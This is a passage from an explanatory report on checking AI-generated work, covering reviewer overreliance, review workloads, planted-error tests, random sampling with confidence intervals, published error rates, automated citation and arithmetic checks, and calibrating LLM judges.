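| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Across all meals, the forcing designs made almost no difference to accuracy. The AI was right for three quarters of the meals, so these figures imply that people's accuracy when it was right fell from about 72% to about 67%. Participants seem to have become somewhat more sceptical of the AI's suggestions, whether wrong or right. That trade-off may suit a hospital, where a missed error can do great harm, better than an office where a false alarm does as much harm as a missed error.

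The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment is stronger evidence for making people pause in some way than for having them judge first. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most against wrong suggestions, so an organisation that adopts one should expect staff to look for ways around it.

Later evidence on the order is mixed. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to consult an AI model either before or after working through difficult diagnostic cases on their own. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). But those who saw it first did significantly better, by 8.9%, on the final diagnosis and the next steps.

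This doesn't refute the case for judging first. Like the MASAI screening trial, this trial measured performance over all cases, whereas Buçinca and colleagues looked separately at the cases where the AI was wrong. The model also scored at least as well on its own as the doctors did with its help. Doctors in this trial who judged first pasted their answers into the AI together with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently first, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. If the purpose is to get two separate opinions, the software should withhold the doctor's answer from the model until the model has given its own.

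*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that most early experiments on reliance, including Buçinca's, used an AI that predicts a single label. A participant can accept or reject a label, but a ten-page draft is usually right in some places and wrong in others. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to office work, in which 214 participants reviewed drafts together with the AI's plan for writing them. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental effort. Asking both sets of questions may have been no help, or even harmful. Participants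 found the question about changing a step more helpful, so an organisation that chose its review questions by staff preference would probably have picked the less effective one.

Writing a whole discharge summary before reading the AI's draft would defeat the purpose of the draft, which is to save time. But a doctor could first jot down the three or four facts that the summary must contain, then check the draft for them. This would take a minute and is meant to catch omissions. None of these experiments tested it.

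### Making each check cheaper

Explanations of an AI's answers have often failed to help people spot the wrong ones, despite many designers' hopes. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices became less accurate when a program recommended the wrong drug and gave a simple, easily understood explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment on different ways of presenting AI advice, found that richer interfaces changed how often people followed the advice but did not help them tell good advice from bad. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and in about two thirds of these the AI had been right.

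In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain from checking. In their experiments, people solved mazes with an AI's help. An explanation that showed the way through the maze reduced overreliance when the maze was hard, because following a marked path is much quicker than searching for one. It made little difference in easy mazes, where people could check the answer quickly without it. Fok and Weld concluded in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation helps a person catch errors only to the extent that it lets her verify the answer, and that most explanations do not.

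The antidepressant experiment fits this account. A clinician who reads that a program chose a drug because of the patient's symptoms learns something about the program but little about whether the drug is right. A marked path through a maze is easier to check, because anyone can see whether it runs into a wall.

In written work, the closest equivalent to the marked path is a link from each claim to the passage that supports it. Suppose a report makes 40 factual claims. If a checker needs three minutes to find the source and the right passage for each claim, the search takes two hours. If each passage appears beside its claim and comparing them takes 30 seconds, she needs 20 minutes. With such a display, an editor at KPMG would have seen 71% in the research next to 55% in the report.

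The link has to lead to the specific passage, because searching the whole document for it would take up most of the time saved. Software that can misread a source can also link to the wrong passage, and a hurried reader may not open the link because a sentence with one looks well supported. Showing the passage on the page without a click removes at least one reason to skip it. Even accurate links don't reveal omissions, which have no sentence to attach a link to, or show that a source is outdated.

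### Whether there are enough hours

Before an organisation promises to review every output, it should multiply the number of outputs by the time each check takes and compare the result with the hours its staff have. Suppose the insurer now sends 400 letters a day and a careful check takes six minutes. Checking them all takes 40 hours a day. If the clerks flag 13.5% of the letters, as the clerk in the earlier example did, and each flag takes ten minutes to resolve, the 54 flagged letters add another nine hours. Three clerks who can each read carefully for five hours a day supply 15 of the 49 hours the insurer needs.

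The three clerks don't have time to give all 400 letters a six-minute check. If the manager doesn't decide what to cut, the clerks will, probably by reading faster. Leaving aside the time for flags, they can spend two and a quarter minutes on each letter, or spend the full six minutes on 150 letters and leave the other 250 unread. The table assumes that 5% of the letters are wrong, which makes 20 a day, and that a six-minute check catches 80% of the errors in the letters it covers.

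| How the clerks use 15 hours | Letters read | Detection rate on those letters | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes each, letters picked at random | 150 | 80% | 6 of 20 |
| Six minutes each, picked so that they contain half the errors | 150 | 80% | 8 of 20 |
| Two and a quarter minutes each, detection falls to 30% | 400 | 30% | 6 of 20 |
| Two and a quarter minutes each, detection falls to 50% | 400 | 50% | 10 of 20 |

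Skimming every letter catches more errors than carefully reading a random selection, as long as the rushed detection rate stays above 30%. If the insurer can tell which letters are risky, such as those refusing a claim, carefully reading those catches more unless the rushed rate stays above 40%. The insurer can't choose sensibly without measuring what share of errors its clerks catch at each speed. It can also hire more clerks, send fewer letters through the system, or shorten each check. Linking the statements in each letter to their sources could cut a check from six minutes to two, which would reduce the 40 hours of reading to about 13.

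Software teams already face this problem. In research from July 2026, He and colleagues followed 802 developers as AI raised the volume of code that people had to review. Kamalı and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies, report that AI assistants speed up individual coding tasks by more than 50%, but that AI-generated contributions need more rounds of review than human-written ones. Together, these effects multiply the time needed for review. Suppose a team submits 40 changes a week and spends half an hour reviewing each, for a total of 20 hours. If AI raises the number of changes to 60 and extra rounds raise the review time to 45 minutes each, the team needs 45 hours, more than twice as long, to review 50% more changes.

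Hopkins makes the same point about drafting. If a tool saves ten minutes of writing but an experienced colleague then spends fifteen minutes checking sources and making sure the right version goes out, the work has moved to her. He accepts that this can be sensible if the organisation counts her time. Otherwise, the organisation may give her more drafts than she can check while its risk register still lists human review.

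### The case against relying on reviewers

Laws and official policies now often require humans to oversee automated decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that many do harm. He argued that people mostly can't provide the required oversight, since they defer to bad advice and override good advice. Requiring oversight therefore makes a flawed algorithm look safe without making it safe, which lets an agency adopt a system it could not otherwise defend. When the system fails, the agency and the company that built it can blame the employee who approved the decision. Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it is appropriate to use one at all and that the proposed oversight works, and he wants the public to be able to review these justifications.

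The EDPS accepts much of this diagnosis, and its paper disputes several assumptions about oversight. One is that a system will hand unusual cases over to a person, although many systems cannot recognise them. Another is that a decision is not automated as long as a person makes it in the end, even if she nearly always follows the system's recommendation. The EDPS also rejects the idea that oversight can make up for a defective system. It cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsuitable cancer treatments in a number of cases. The company relied on doctors to catch the errors, but many lacked the time to challenge the system or did not understand it well enough to do so.

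The EDPS's view of blame is close to Green's. When a controller misses a critical alert, the EDPS wants investigators to ask not only why she failed to act but also why the system produced more alerts than she could manage. It differs from Green on oversight, which it wants to improve and keep as one of several safeguards. Besides the measures already described, it proposes outside audits of how reviewers behave and a second reviewer for critical decisions. The second reviewer can check the first one's decision or judge the case without knowing what the first one decided.

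Two reviewers who each catch 70% of errors would together catch 91% if their misses were unrelated, because the second would catch 70% of what the first missed. In practice their misses are related, since they read the same fluent text and lack the same information. The doctors in the paediatric trial caught only 27% of wrongly expanded abbreviations. Adding a second, similar doctor would raise that to 47% at best and double the hours. Giving the reviewers the original shorthand might well catch more errors and cost less.

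The strongest reply to Green is that some reviews work. The review of speech-recognition notes in the previous section, for example, removed most of the serious errors. His premise that people can't do the job is therefore too general, though it holds for many of the review jobs they are given. The EDPS's measures are only proposals, and an agency can adopt all of them on paper as easily as it can write "human review". Hopkins would be more concerned if people were not involved at all, but still wants proof that they can catch realistic failures under normal working conditions. An agency without such proof has not answered Green's objection, even if its reviewers are good.

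### Testing the reviewers

Burugupalli and colleagues propose a scheme in which an organisation has to validate human review as a control, just as it would validate a piece of software. The organisation must still assess the risk even when a reviewer is present. It first scores the AI system from 1 to 10 for how independently it acts, then multiplies that score by factors for how hard the results are to reverse, how hard they are to understand, and how much they could affect patients.

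In one of their examples, an agent plans and carries out a study of how common a disease is and how doctors treat it. It scores 8 for independence, its results are easy to reverse and to understand (a factor of 1 each), and it could affect patients indirectly (1.25). The total is 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10, which is high risk. People approve the research question, the choice of patients, the analysis plan and the final report, but the organisation has to calculate the score before it counts these controls as reducing the risk. The authors call the factors illustrative, so the exact total matters less than the order of these steps.

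The most direct way to test a review is to plant errors in the material being reviewed. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends the practice mainly because it keeps people alert. It also lets employers count the errors that reviewers miss during ordinary work, as researchers do in simulations.

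The insurer could use the same method to fill in the missing part of its table. Suppose it plants 50 errors among its letters and the clerk catches 40 of them, a detection rate of 80%. If she also caught 40 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 50 real errors, and she missed about 10. This estimate is rough because only 50 errors were planted. Her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%, so she may have missed between about 5 and 20 real errors. The insurer still learns far more from this estimate than it would from an agreement rate. An audit of a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure doesn't show whether the officers were catching the system's errors, because officers who caught every error would also agree with it 95% of the time if it were right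 that often.

The calculation only works if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. An insurer that plants misspelled names, which are easy to spot, will overestimate how many real errors its clerks catch. It would do better to collect errors that its own system has made and plant them in other letters. Each kind of error needs its own group, because a clerk who catches most fabrications may miss most misreadings. But small groups give imprecise estimates. A clerk who catches 8 errors out of 10 could have a true detection rate anywhere from 49% to 94%.

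Planting too many errors also distorts what the insurer wants to measure. Fifty planted errors in 1,000 letters would double the share of wrong letters from 5% to 10%, and people catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. Planting ten a month for five months would disturb the work less. The insurer must also remove any planted errors the clerk missed before the letters go out, so it needs the control over versions that the Florida lawyer lacked.

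## Measuring the error rate by sampling

An organisation can plant errors to test its reviewers, but it also needs to know how often the system itself is wrong. It can estimate the error rate among many thousands of outputs by having people carefully check a few hundred picked at random, and it can calculate how far off the estimate might be.

### Deciding what counts as an error

Reviewers have to define what counts as an error before they draw the sample, and the definition should cover how serious an error is. In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians at UC Davis Health, a hospital system in California, tried out software that drafts notes from recorded consultations (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). On the grading form, they marked whether a draft misreported something from the visit, left out something the physician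 would have included, invented something, or showed bias that could lead to unfair treatment. They then rated each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (a risk of serious and imminent harm if left uncorrected). For example, naming the wrong heart test scored 2, and wrongly stating that the patient had diabetes scored 4.

Of the 356 drafts the physicians graded, 114 (32%) had at least one error rated 1 or higher, but only 19 (5.3%) had one rated 4 or 5. As with KPMG's citations, the error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error.

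The error rate also depends on the unit counted. In a chart of factual errors in real ChatGPT use, OpenAI reports that 12.7% of the claims made by its model o3 were incorrect, while 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For the later model gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The improvement is nearly threefold by claim and more than fourfold by response. For an insurer's letters, the whole letter is probably the right unit, because one wrong statement about the policy is enough to mislead the customer.

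### Drawing and checking the sample

In a random sample, every output has the same chance of selection. The insurer from the previous section sends 400 letters a day, or about 8,000 in a month of 20 working days. A computer can pick 20 a day at random from a numbered list, which makes 400 a month. Checking each day's 20 letters takes two hours, at six minutes each. The first 20 letters each morning would be a worse sample, though easier to collect, because they may all come from one branch. Letters that customers complained about would be worse still, because they contain far more errors than the rest.

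The UC Davis sample was not random. Taylor and colleagues asked each physician to grade 20 drafts, but most graded fewer, typically about 11. Because the physicians had produced anywhere from 10 to 809 notes with the software, the heaviest users had far too little influence on the result. The physicians were also volunteers grading notes from their own consultations. The 5.3% figure describes the 356 drafts in the sample well enough, but it is a less reliable estimate for the 7,545 that the software produced.

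The insurer also has to choose where in the process to draw its sample. Sampling drafts before the clerks see them measures the system's error rate, while sampling letters that have already gone out measures the errors that got past the clerks, which matter more to customers.

Whoever checks the sample needs the same materials and time as any other reviewer, and should not be the clerk who approved the letter. A second person should confirm each error the checker reports. If 12 of 400 letters are wrong and the checker wrongly flags 2% of the correct ones, she adds about 8 false errors to the 12 real ones, and the insurer will measure an error rate of about 5% instead of 3%.

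### From a count to a rate

Suppose the checkers find 12 wrong letters in 400, a rate of 3%. Another 400 letters from the same month might have contained 8 or 17, so the insurer needs a range as well. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose ranges contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards institute, gives a formula named after Edwin Wilson, who introduced it in 1927:

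(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the rate in the sample (0.03), n is the sample size (400), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The numerator is 0.0348 ± 0.0174 and the denominator is 1.0096, so the interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%.

Many people use a shorter formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), which works badly when errors or samples are few. With 1 error in 50 outputs, it gives an impossible lower limit of about −2%, while Wilson's formula gives a range from 0.4% to 10.5%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using methods like the shorter formula when testing a language model on fewer than a few hundred items.

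| Letters checked | Errors found | Rate | 95% interval | Hours at six minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3% | 1.0% to 8.5% | 10 |
| 400 | 12 | 3% | 1.7% to 5.2% | 40 |
| 1,600 | 48 | 3% | 2.3% to 4.0% | 160 |

Halving the width of the interval requires checking about four times as many letters. The total number of letters the insurer sends hardly affects the width, as long as the sample is a small part of that total. A sample of 400 gives about as precise an estimate for 800,000 letters as for 8,000, so sampling suits large organisations particularly well.

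If the checkers find no errors, the true rate may still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance that 300 random letters were all correct would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. The insurer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. By the rule of three, if a random sample of n items contains no errors and n is larger than about 30, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n.

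This assumes that the checkers would have noticed an error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, warns readers of a report of no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the insurer's checkers catch only half of all errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% for the rate of errors they can catch, so the true rate may be as high as 2%. The same correction applies to any count, so twelve errors found at a 50% detection rate imply about 24 in the sample, or 6%.

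The insurer should decide in advance what error rate it will accept. If its limit is 6% and its checkers catch nearly every error, 12 errors in 400 letters is acceptable, because the whole interval lies below the limit. If its limit is 1.5%, the whole interval lies above it and the system needs repair. If its limit is 4%, the interval includes the limit, so the sample is too small to show whether the rate is acceptable. The insurer can then either check more letters or, where an error could do great harm, treat the result as a failure.

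Serious errors need their own limit, but it is hard to show by sampling that a strict limit has been met. Even if checkers find no serious errors in a sample of 300 letters, nearly 80 of the month's 8,000 could still have one. To bring the upper limit of the estimated rate down to one in a thousand, the checkers would need to find no serious errors in 3,000 letters, which would take 300 hours.

### Estimating what both checkers missed

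The insurer can estimate how many errors its checkers miss by having two of them check the same letters separately. Ecologists use this method to count animals they can't see all at once. Suppose the first checker finds 24 errors, the second finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The first checker caught 12 of the second's 20, so her detection rate seems to be 60%. If her 24 errors are 60% of the total, there are 40 errors altogether. The usual formula, 24 × 20 ÷ 12, gives the same total. Together the checkers found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 errors, so about 8 remain unfound.

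With so few errors, the estimate is rough, and the true total could by chance be nearer 50. A more serious problem is that the method assumes an error one checker finds is no easier than average for the other to find. In practice, both tend to find the obvious errors and miss the hard ones. Suppose the letters contain another 20 errors that neither checker could have spotted, because the screen doesn't show the document the system misread. The two lists would be the same and the formula would still give 40, but the true total would be 60. Similarly, two doctors like those in the paediatric trial would probably both miss many of the wrongly expanded abbreviations.

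The estimate is also too low if the checkers talk while they work, because their lists then overlap more, and too high if one concentrates on figures and the other on omissions, because their lists then overlap less. The insurer can reduce these problems by estimating each kind of error separately, as long as it finds enough of each. It can also give one difficult subset to a specialist with unlimited time. Planting errors is another way to estimate the detection rate.

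### Sampling more where errors do more harm

A random sample of 400 letters may contain very few of the ones that matter most. Suppose 800 of the month's 8,000 letters refuse a claim and the other 7,200 are routine. A simple random sample would include only about 40 refusals. If 4 of these were wrong, the interval for their error rate would run from 4% to 23%, which is too wide to be much use.

The insurer can instead sample 200 letters from each group and then adjust for the difference in their sizes.

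| | Letters in the month | Letters checked | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated wrong letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 800 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 80 |
| Routine letters | 7,200 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 144 |
| All letters | 8,000 | 400 | 24 | 2.8% | 224 |

The insurer has to weight each group's error rate by its share of all letters, which gives 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%. Dividing the 24 errors by the 400 sampled letters would give 6%, more than twice the right answer, because refusals make up half of the sample but only a tenth of all letters.

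The interval for refusals now runs from about 7% to 15%, but the estimate of the overall error rate is slightly less precise than it would be with a simple random sample. That trade-off is usually worthwhile if a wrong refusal can leave a family without the money to repair its home. The insurer must record how likely each letter was to enter the sample, because it can't work out the weights later without that record.

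### Batches, drift and changes to the system

Factories have long used samples to decide whether to accept a delivery. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the current international standard, covers records and administrative procedures as well as goods. The buyer and supplier agree on an acceptance quality limit, the highest average percentage of defective items they will tolerate. The buyer then checks a sample from each batch and accepts the batch if the sample contains few enough defective items. Inspection becomes stricter if quality falls and lighter if it stays good, and the buyer can eventually accept some batches from a reliable supplier without checking them.

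Suppose the insurer checks 80 letters from each batch and accepts the batch if it finds no more than 2 errors. It will accept about 95% of batches in which 1% of letters are wrong, 23% of those in which 5% are wrong, and 4% of those in which 8% are wrong. Passing the check therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular batch is good. ANSI, the American standards body, says the threat of refusal is meant to press the producer to keep its average quality within the limit. An outside contractor would feel that pressure if it had to correct every refused batch at its own expense.

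A control chart helps detect gradual decline, or drift. The insurer plots the error rate in each week's sample and investigates when it crosses a limit, usually set three standard errors above the normal rate (a standard error measures how much a sample's rate varies by chance). With 100 letters a week and a normal rate of 3%, the limit is 3% + 3 × 1.7%, or about 8.1%, so 9 or more errors trigger an investigation. If the underlying rate is still 3%, this happens less than once in 200 weeks. But if the rate doubles to 6%, each weekly sample has about a one-in-seven chance of reaching 9 errors, so the insurer may need around seven weeks to notice. With a lower limit, the insurer would notice the change sooner but have more false alarms.

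These methods work better for a machine that makes the same part all day than for a language model, because a worn tool damages parts more or less at random, while AI errors cluster. If the insurer's software misreads the clause on burst pipes, it may get nearly every letter about burst pipes wrong and nearly every other letter right. A random sample still gives a fair estimate for the month it came from, because it includes each topic roughly in proportion. But the insurer can't assume that next month will be similar. After a hard frost, letters about burst pipes might rise from 2% of the total to 20%, and the error rate would rise sharply even though the software hadn't changed. Several months of accepted batches from a mild autumn therefore wouldn't justify checking fewer letters in January. Separate charts for each type of claim would help, though each would be based on fewer letters.

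Clustering also makes the estimate less precise when checkers save time by checking related outputs together. Suppose they open 40 customers' files and read ten letters in each. The letters in a file rely on the same policy, so they tend to be right or wrong together. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between letters in the same file, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8. The 400 letters then give only as much information as about 143 independent ones, and the interval for a 3% error rate widens to between 1.2% and 7.3%. The effect can be larger. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing language models, reports from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that standard errors can more than triple once analysts allow for repeated answers to the same question. Tripling the standard error has the same effect as losing eight ninths of the sample.

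The insurer needs a new sample whenever someone changes the model, the system prompt or the documents that the system retrieves, because the old sample came from a different system. Acceptance rules that reward a good record assume one continuing process. A companion standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), covers batches that may not come from one, so it is probably the better guide for the first weeks after a change.

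A new sample may not show whether the change helped. If the checkers found 12 errors in 400 letters before it and 6 in 400 afterwards, the 95% interval for the difference would run from a worsening of 0.6 percentage points to an improvement of 3.6, even though the observed rate halved. The insurer can learn more from the same amount of checking by running the same requests through both versions, so that neither looks better just because it got easier requests. Britain's Government Digital Service uses a fixed set of test questions in this way for GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers from official guidance. Its *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the team tests each change against six criteria, including factual accuracy and completeness, and tries to improve at least one without making the others worse. After months of use, test questions may no longer resemble what people ask, so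 a team still needs fresh samples from real use.

### Published error rates

When an organisation publishes an error rate for its AI system, how it chose and checked the outputs matters as much as the rate. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the chatbot's accuracy is 90%, up from 76% in the earliest tests. The test is strict, since an answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published government content. Experts and automated tools graded the answers. The team reviewed 1,084 question-and-answer pairs in one pilot and the answers to 1,338 questions in another, but it does not explain how it chose them or which answers the 90% is based on. If the figure came from a random sample of 1,338 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would be about 8.5% to 11.7%.

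That interval would not measure accuracy on particular subjects. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), from a British group that explains tax to people on low incomes, describes a test with common tax questions. The chatbot said that someone who gave a house to their sister would owe no capital gains tax, which can be badly wrong. LITRG's results suggested that accuracy on tax was below 90%, though it acknowledges that its sample was much smaller. The two findings are compatible because overall accuracy can be high even when accuracy on one subject is low.

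In a British Home Office trial of software that summarises asylum interviews, specialists reviewed every summary before officials used it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete (*Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*, 2025). Reviewing every summary avoids the uncertainty of a sample, but the Home Office had picked the two participating offices because they were available, so the rate elsewhere could differ. The digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group point out that nobody knows how the errors were spread across nationalities, languages or complex cases. An overall rate of 9% could mean 5% for nine-tenths of applicants and 45% for the rest.

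The Home Office also found no sign that the summaries affected the quality of decisions, but the officials worked only with summaries that had passed the specialists' check. If the Home Office rolled the software out without that check, officials would also receive the bad 9%, and the trial provides no evidence about how they would handle those. The Home Office recommends continuous monitoring in the early stages of any rollout.

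Outsiders can audit a system too. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by European public broadcasters, journalists rated more than 3,000 AI answers about the news. Almost half had at least one significant issue, and a fifth had major accuracy problems. The BBC had earlier found significant issues in 51% of answers, but EBU and BBC researchers warn against comparing that figure with the new overall result, because the new study covered many more publishers. That comparison would suggest almost no progress, although the share in the BBC's own samples fell from 51% to 37%.

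The EU's Digital Services Act requires social media platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. TikTok (2025) claimed an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, and Social Media Today reports a company figure of 97.6% for automated decisions in the second half. Both figures are for decisions about users' posts, not AI-written text, and they may not measure the same thing. The second is the share of enforcement decisions that were correct, so it leaves out harmful posts that the system never flagged.

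In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy calls the accuracy figures that platforms have published under this rule essentially meaningless. He wants platforms to have people judge samples of content, then publish the share of removals that were justified and the share of harmful posts that the system caught. He argues that successful appeals are a poor substitute because many people never appeal wrongful removals, and some groups appeal more than others. An insurer that measures errors by counting complaints has the same problem, because a customer wrongly told that her policy doesn't cover a burst pipe may just pay the plumber.

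## Automated checks and AI reviewers

An insurer that samples 400 of its 8,000 monthly letters learns roughly how many are wrong, but it can correct only the wrong ones in the sample. A program can check all 8,000 before they go out. Some programs apply a fixed test, such as whether a cited document exists. Others use a second AI model to check whether the letter is right, and that model can be wrong too.

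### Checks that need no judgement

*HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of invented references in conference papers, sets out a procedure for checking citations by hand. The checker follows any link or identifier in the citation, or searches for the title if there is none. She calls the citation fabricated if she finds no such work, or if the closest match differs in at least two key details, such as the title, authors, venue or page numbers. The rule is lenient, so one of KPMG's citations with only a reworded title would pass.

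Software can do the same for thousands of citations, though not very reliably yet. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five tools on documents with invented references. The tools often gave useful warnings, but they misread reference lists, relied on databases with gaps and gave inconsistent results. A citation that a tool can't find may therefore be real. A newer system, described in Tong, Nie and Zhang's *CiteAnchor* (2026), adapts its search to the type of source. It scored 0.841 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are right. Tools also tend to do better on fake citations made for a test than on those found in real papers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which GPT-5.2's F1 score fell from 96% on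 the made-for-test citations to 33% on those from real papers.

Figures are easier to check, because a program can redo the arithmetic. It can add up a column, recalculate a percentage, or subtract the excess from a claim and compare the result with the payment in the letter. It can also compare related totals. In May 2026, EY Canada recalled a report whose summary put the world market for loyalty points at more than US$200bn, with 30% to 50% of it unused, or US$60bn to US$100bn. Later pages put the unused points alone at more than US$200bn. Abdul Ghani, an accounting manager writing in a magazine for accountants, calls this a US$200bn error, though the gap between the two figures for unused points could be as little as about US$100bn.

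Ghani thinks an accountant would have caught the error with an analytical review, which compares each figure with the value that related figures suggest. He is probably right, because a reader could see from the report alone that its figure for the unused part of the market was as large as its figure for the whole. A program could make the same comparison if it recognised that both passages described the same market. But the contradiction doesn't show which figure is correct, and both may be wrong.

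Programmers check code by running it on inputs for which they know the right result. These tests catch many errors that a reader would miss, but only in the situations someone thought to test. If the model that wrote the code also wrote the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding of what the customer wanted.

All these checks take little effort to run, and an organisation can repeat them after every edit. But they miss errors of meaning, such as KPMG's misquoted figure of 55%, which would have passed a citation check and an arithmetic check.

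### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge is a language model that grades or checks another model's output. The insurer might set one up in four steps:

1. Someone writes the standard as a question with a fixed set of answers. For example, does the policy support this statement, contradict it, or not mention it?
2. A program splits the letter into statements and puts each one into the judge's input, together with the question and the relevant part of the policy.
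3. The judge writes an answer, usually with a reason and the passage it relied on.
4. The program flags the letter if the judge answers "contradict" or "not mention" for any statement.

This procedure can't find omissions, because it starts from the statements in the letter. To find omissions, the program has to start from a list of facts the letter should contain and check whether the letter includes each one.

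AI judges make fairly predictable mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared leading models' reasons for wrong verdicts with people's reasons for the right ones. Sometimes the models accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole requirement, such as a letter that gives the deadline for a claim but not the address. In other cases they added their own requirements, and so flagged work that met the standard.

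The insurer therefore has to test its judge before relying on it. People label a random sample of letters as right or wrong, using the policies and without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge then checks the same letters. If it flags 64 of 80 wrong letters and 55 of 920 correct ones, its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is about 6%. Its verdicts match people's labels on 93% of the letters, but reporting only that figure would be a mistake, because a judge that never flagged anything would match them on 92%.

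### Correcting the judge's count

Suppose this judge now reads all 8,000 letters and flags 12% of them. The share of wrong letters is not 12%, because the judge misses some errors and flags some correct letters. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

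Here, sensitivity (the detection rate) is 0.80, and specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate) is 0.94. The estimate is (0.12 + 0.94 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.94 − 1) = 0.06 ÷ 0.74, or about 8%.

The formula comes from counting both the correct flags and the false ones. If r is the true error rate, the judge flags 80% of the wrong letters and 6% of the correct ones. It flagged 12% of all letters, so 0.12 = 0.80 × r + 0.06 × (1 − r), which gives r = 8.1%. In every 1,000 letters, about 81 are wrong, and the judge flags 65 of them plus 55 of the 919 correct ones. The uncorrected figure is most misleading when errors are rare. If only 1% of the letters were wrong, the judge would still flag 6.7%.

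The corrected rate has a wider margin of error than a rate from an ordinary sample, because the judge's detection and false-alarm rates are themselves estimates. With 1,000 labelled letters, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval from about 5.8% to 10.6%. With only 100 wrong and 100 correct labelled letters, the interval would run from under 1% to about 13%, mainly because 100 correct letters are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate of 6% precisely.

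The insurer could also have estimated the error rate from the human labels alone. People found 80 errors in those 1,000 random letters, which gives an interval from 6.5% to 9.8%, narrower than the one from the judge's reading of all 8,000. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested seven judges on a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbot answers. For all seven, the human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate. On an easier benchmark, they found a judge that improved on the labels alone. So a judge has to be very accurate before it can measure an error rate more precisely than the labels that the insurer needs anyway to test it.

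The judge can still save work if the insurer labels letters once and uses the results for many months. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the share of wrong letters changes, as long as the judge's detection and false-alarm rates don't. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly reuse can fail when those rates change. Fiedler had judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, the formula's denominator, was 0.38 with one model's answers and 0.09 with the other's. Random guessing would give 0. When he used one set of labels to correct the results for both models, a biology comparison favoured the wrong model with high apparent confidence.

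Even with a good judge, the corrected error rate is sensitive to small changes in the judge's accuracy. If the insurer replaces its drafting model and the judge's specificity falls from 0.94 to 0.90, a flagged share of 12% now means a true error rate of 3%, but the old correction would still give 8%. If the judge flags 5% of the letters, less than its supposed false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative error rate. This impossible result is a useful warning, and the insurer should label some new letters before concluding that the system makes no errors.

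### Two checks with the same blind spot

Like two human reviewers, two judges catch fewer errors together if they tend to miss the same ones. If each misses 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of errors get past both. But if the second judge misses 60% of the errors that the first one missed, 0.20 × 0.60 = 12% get past both, three times as many, even though each judge still misses 20% on its own.

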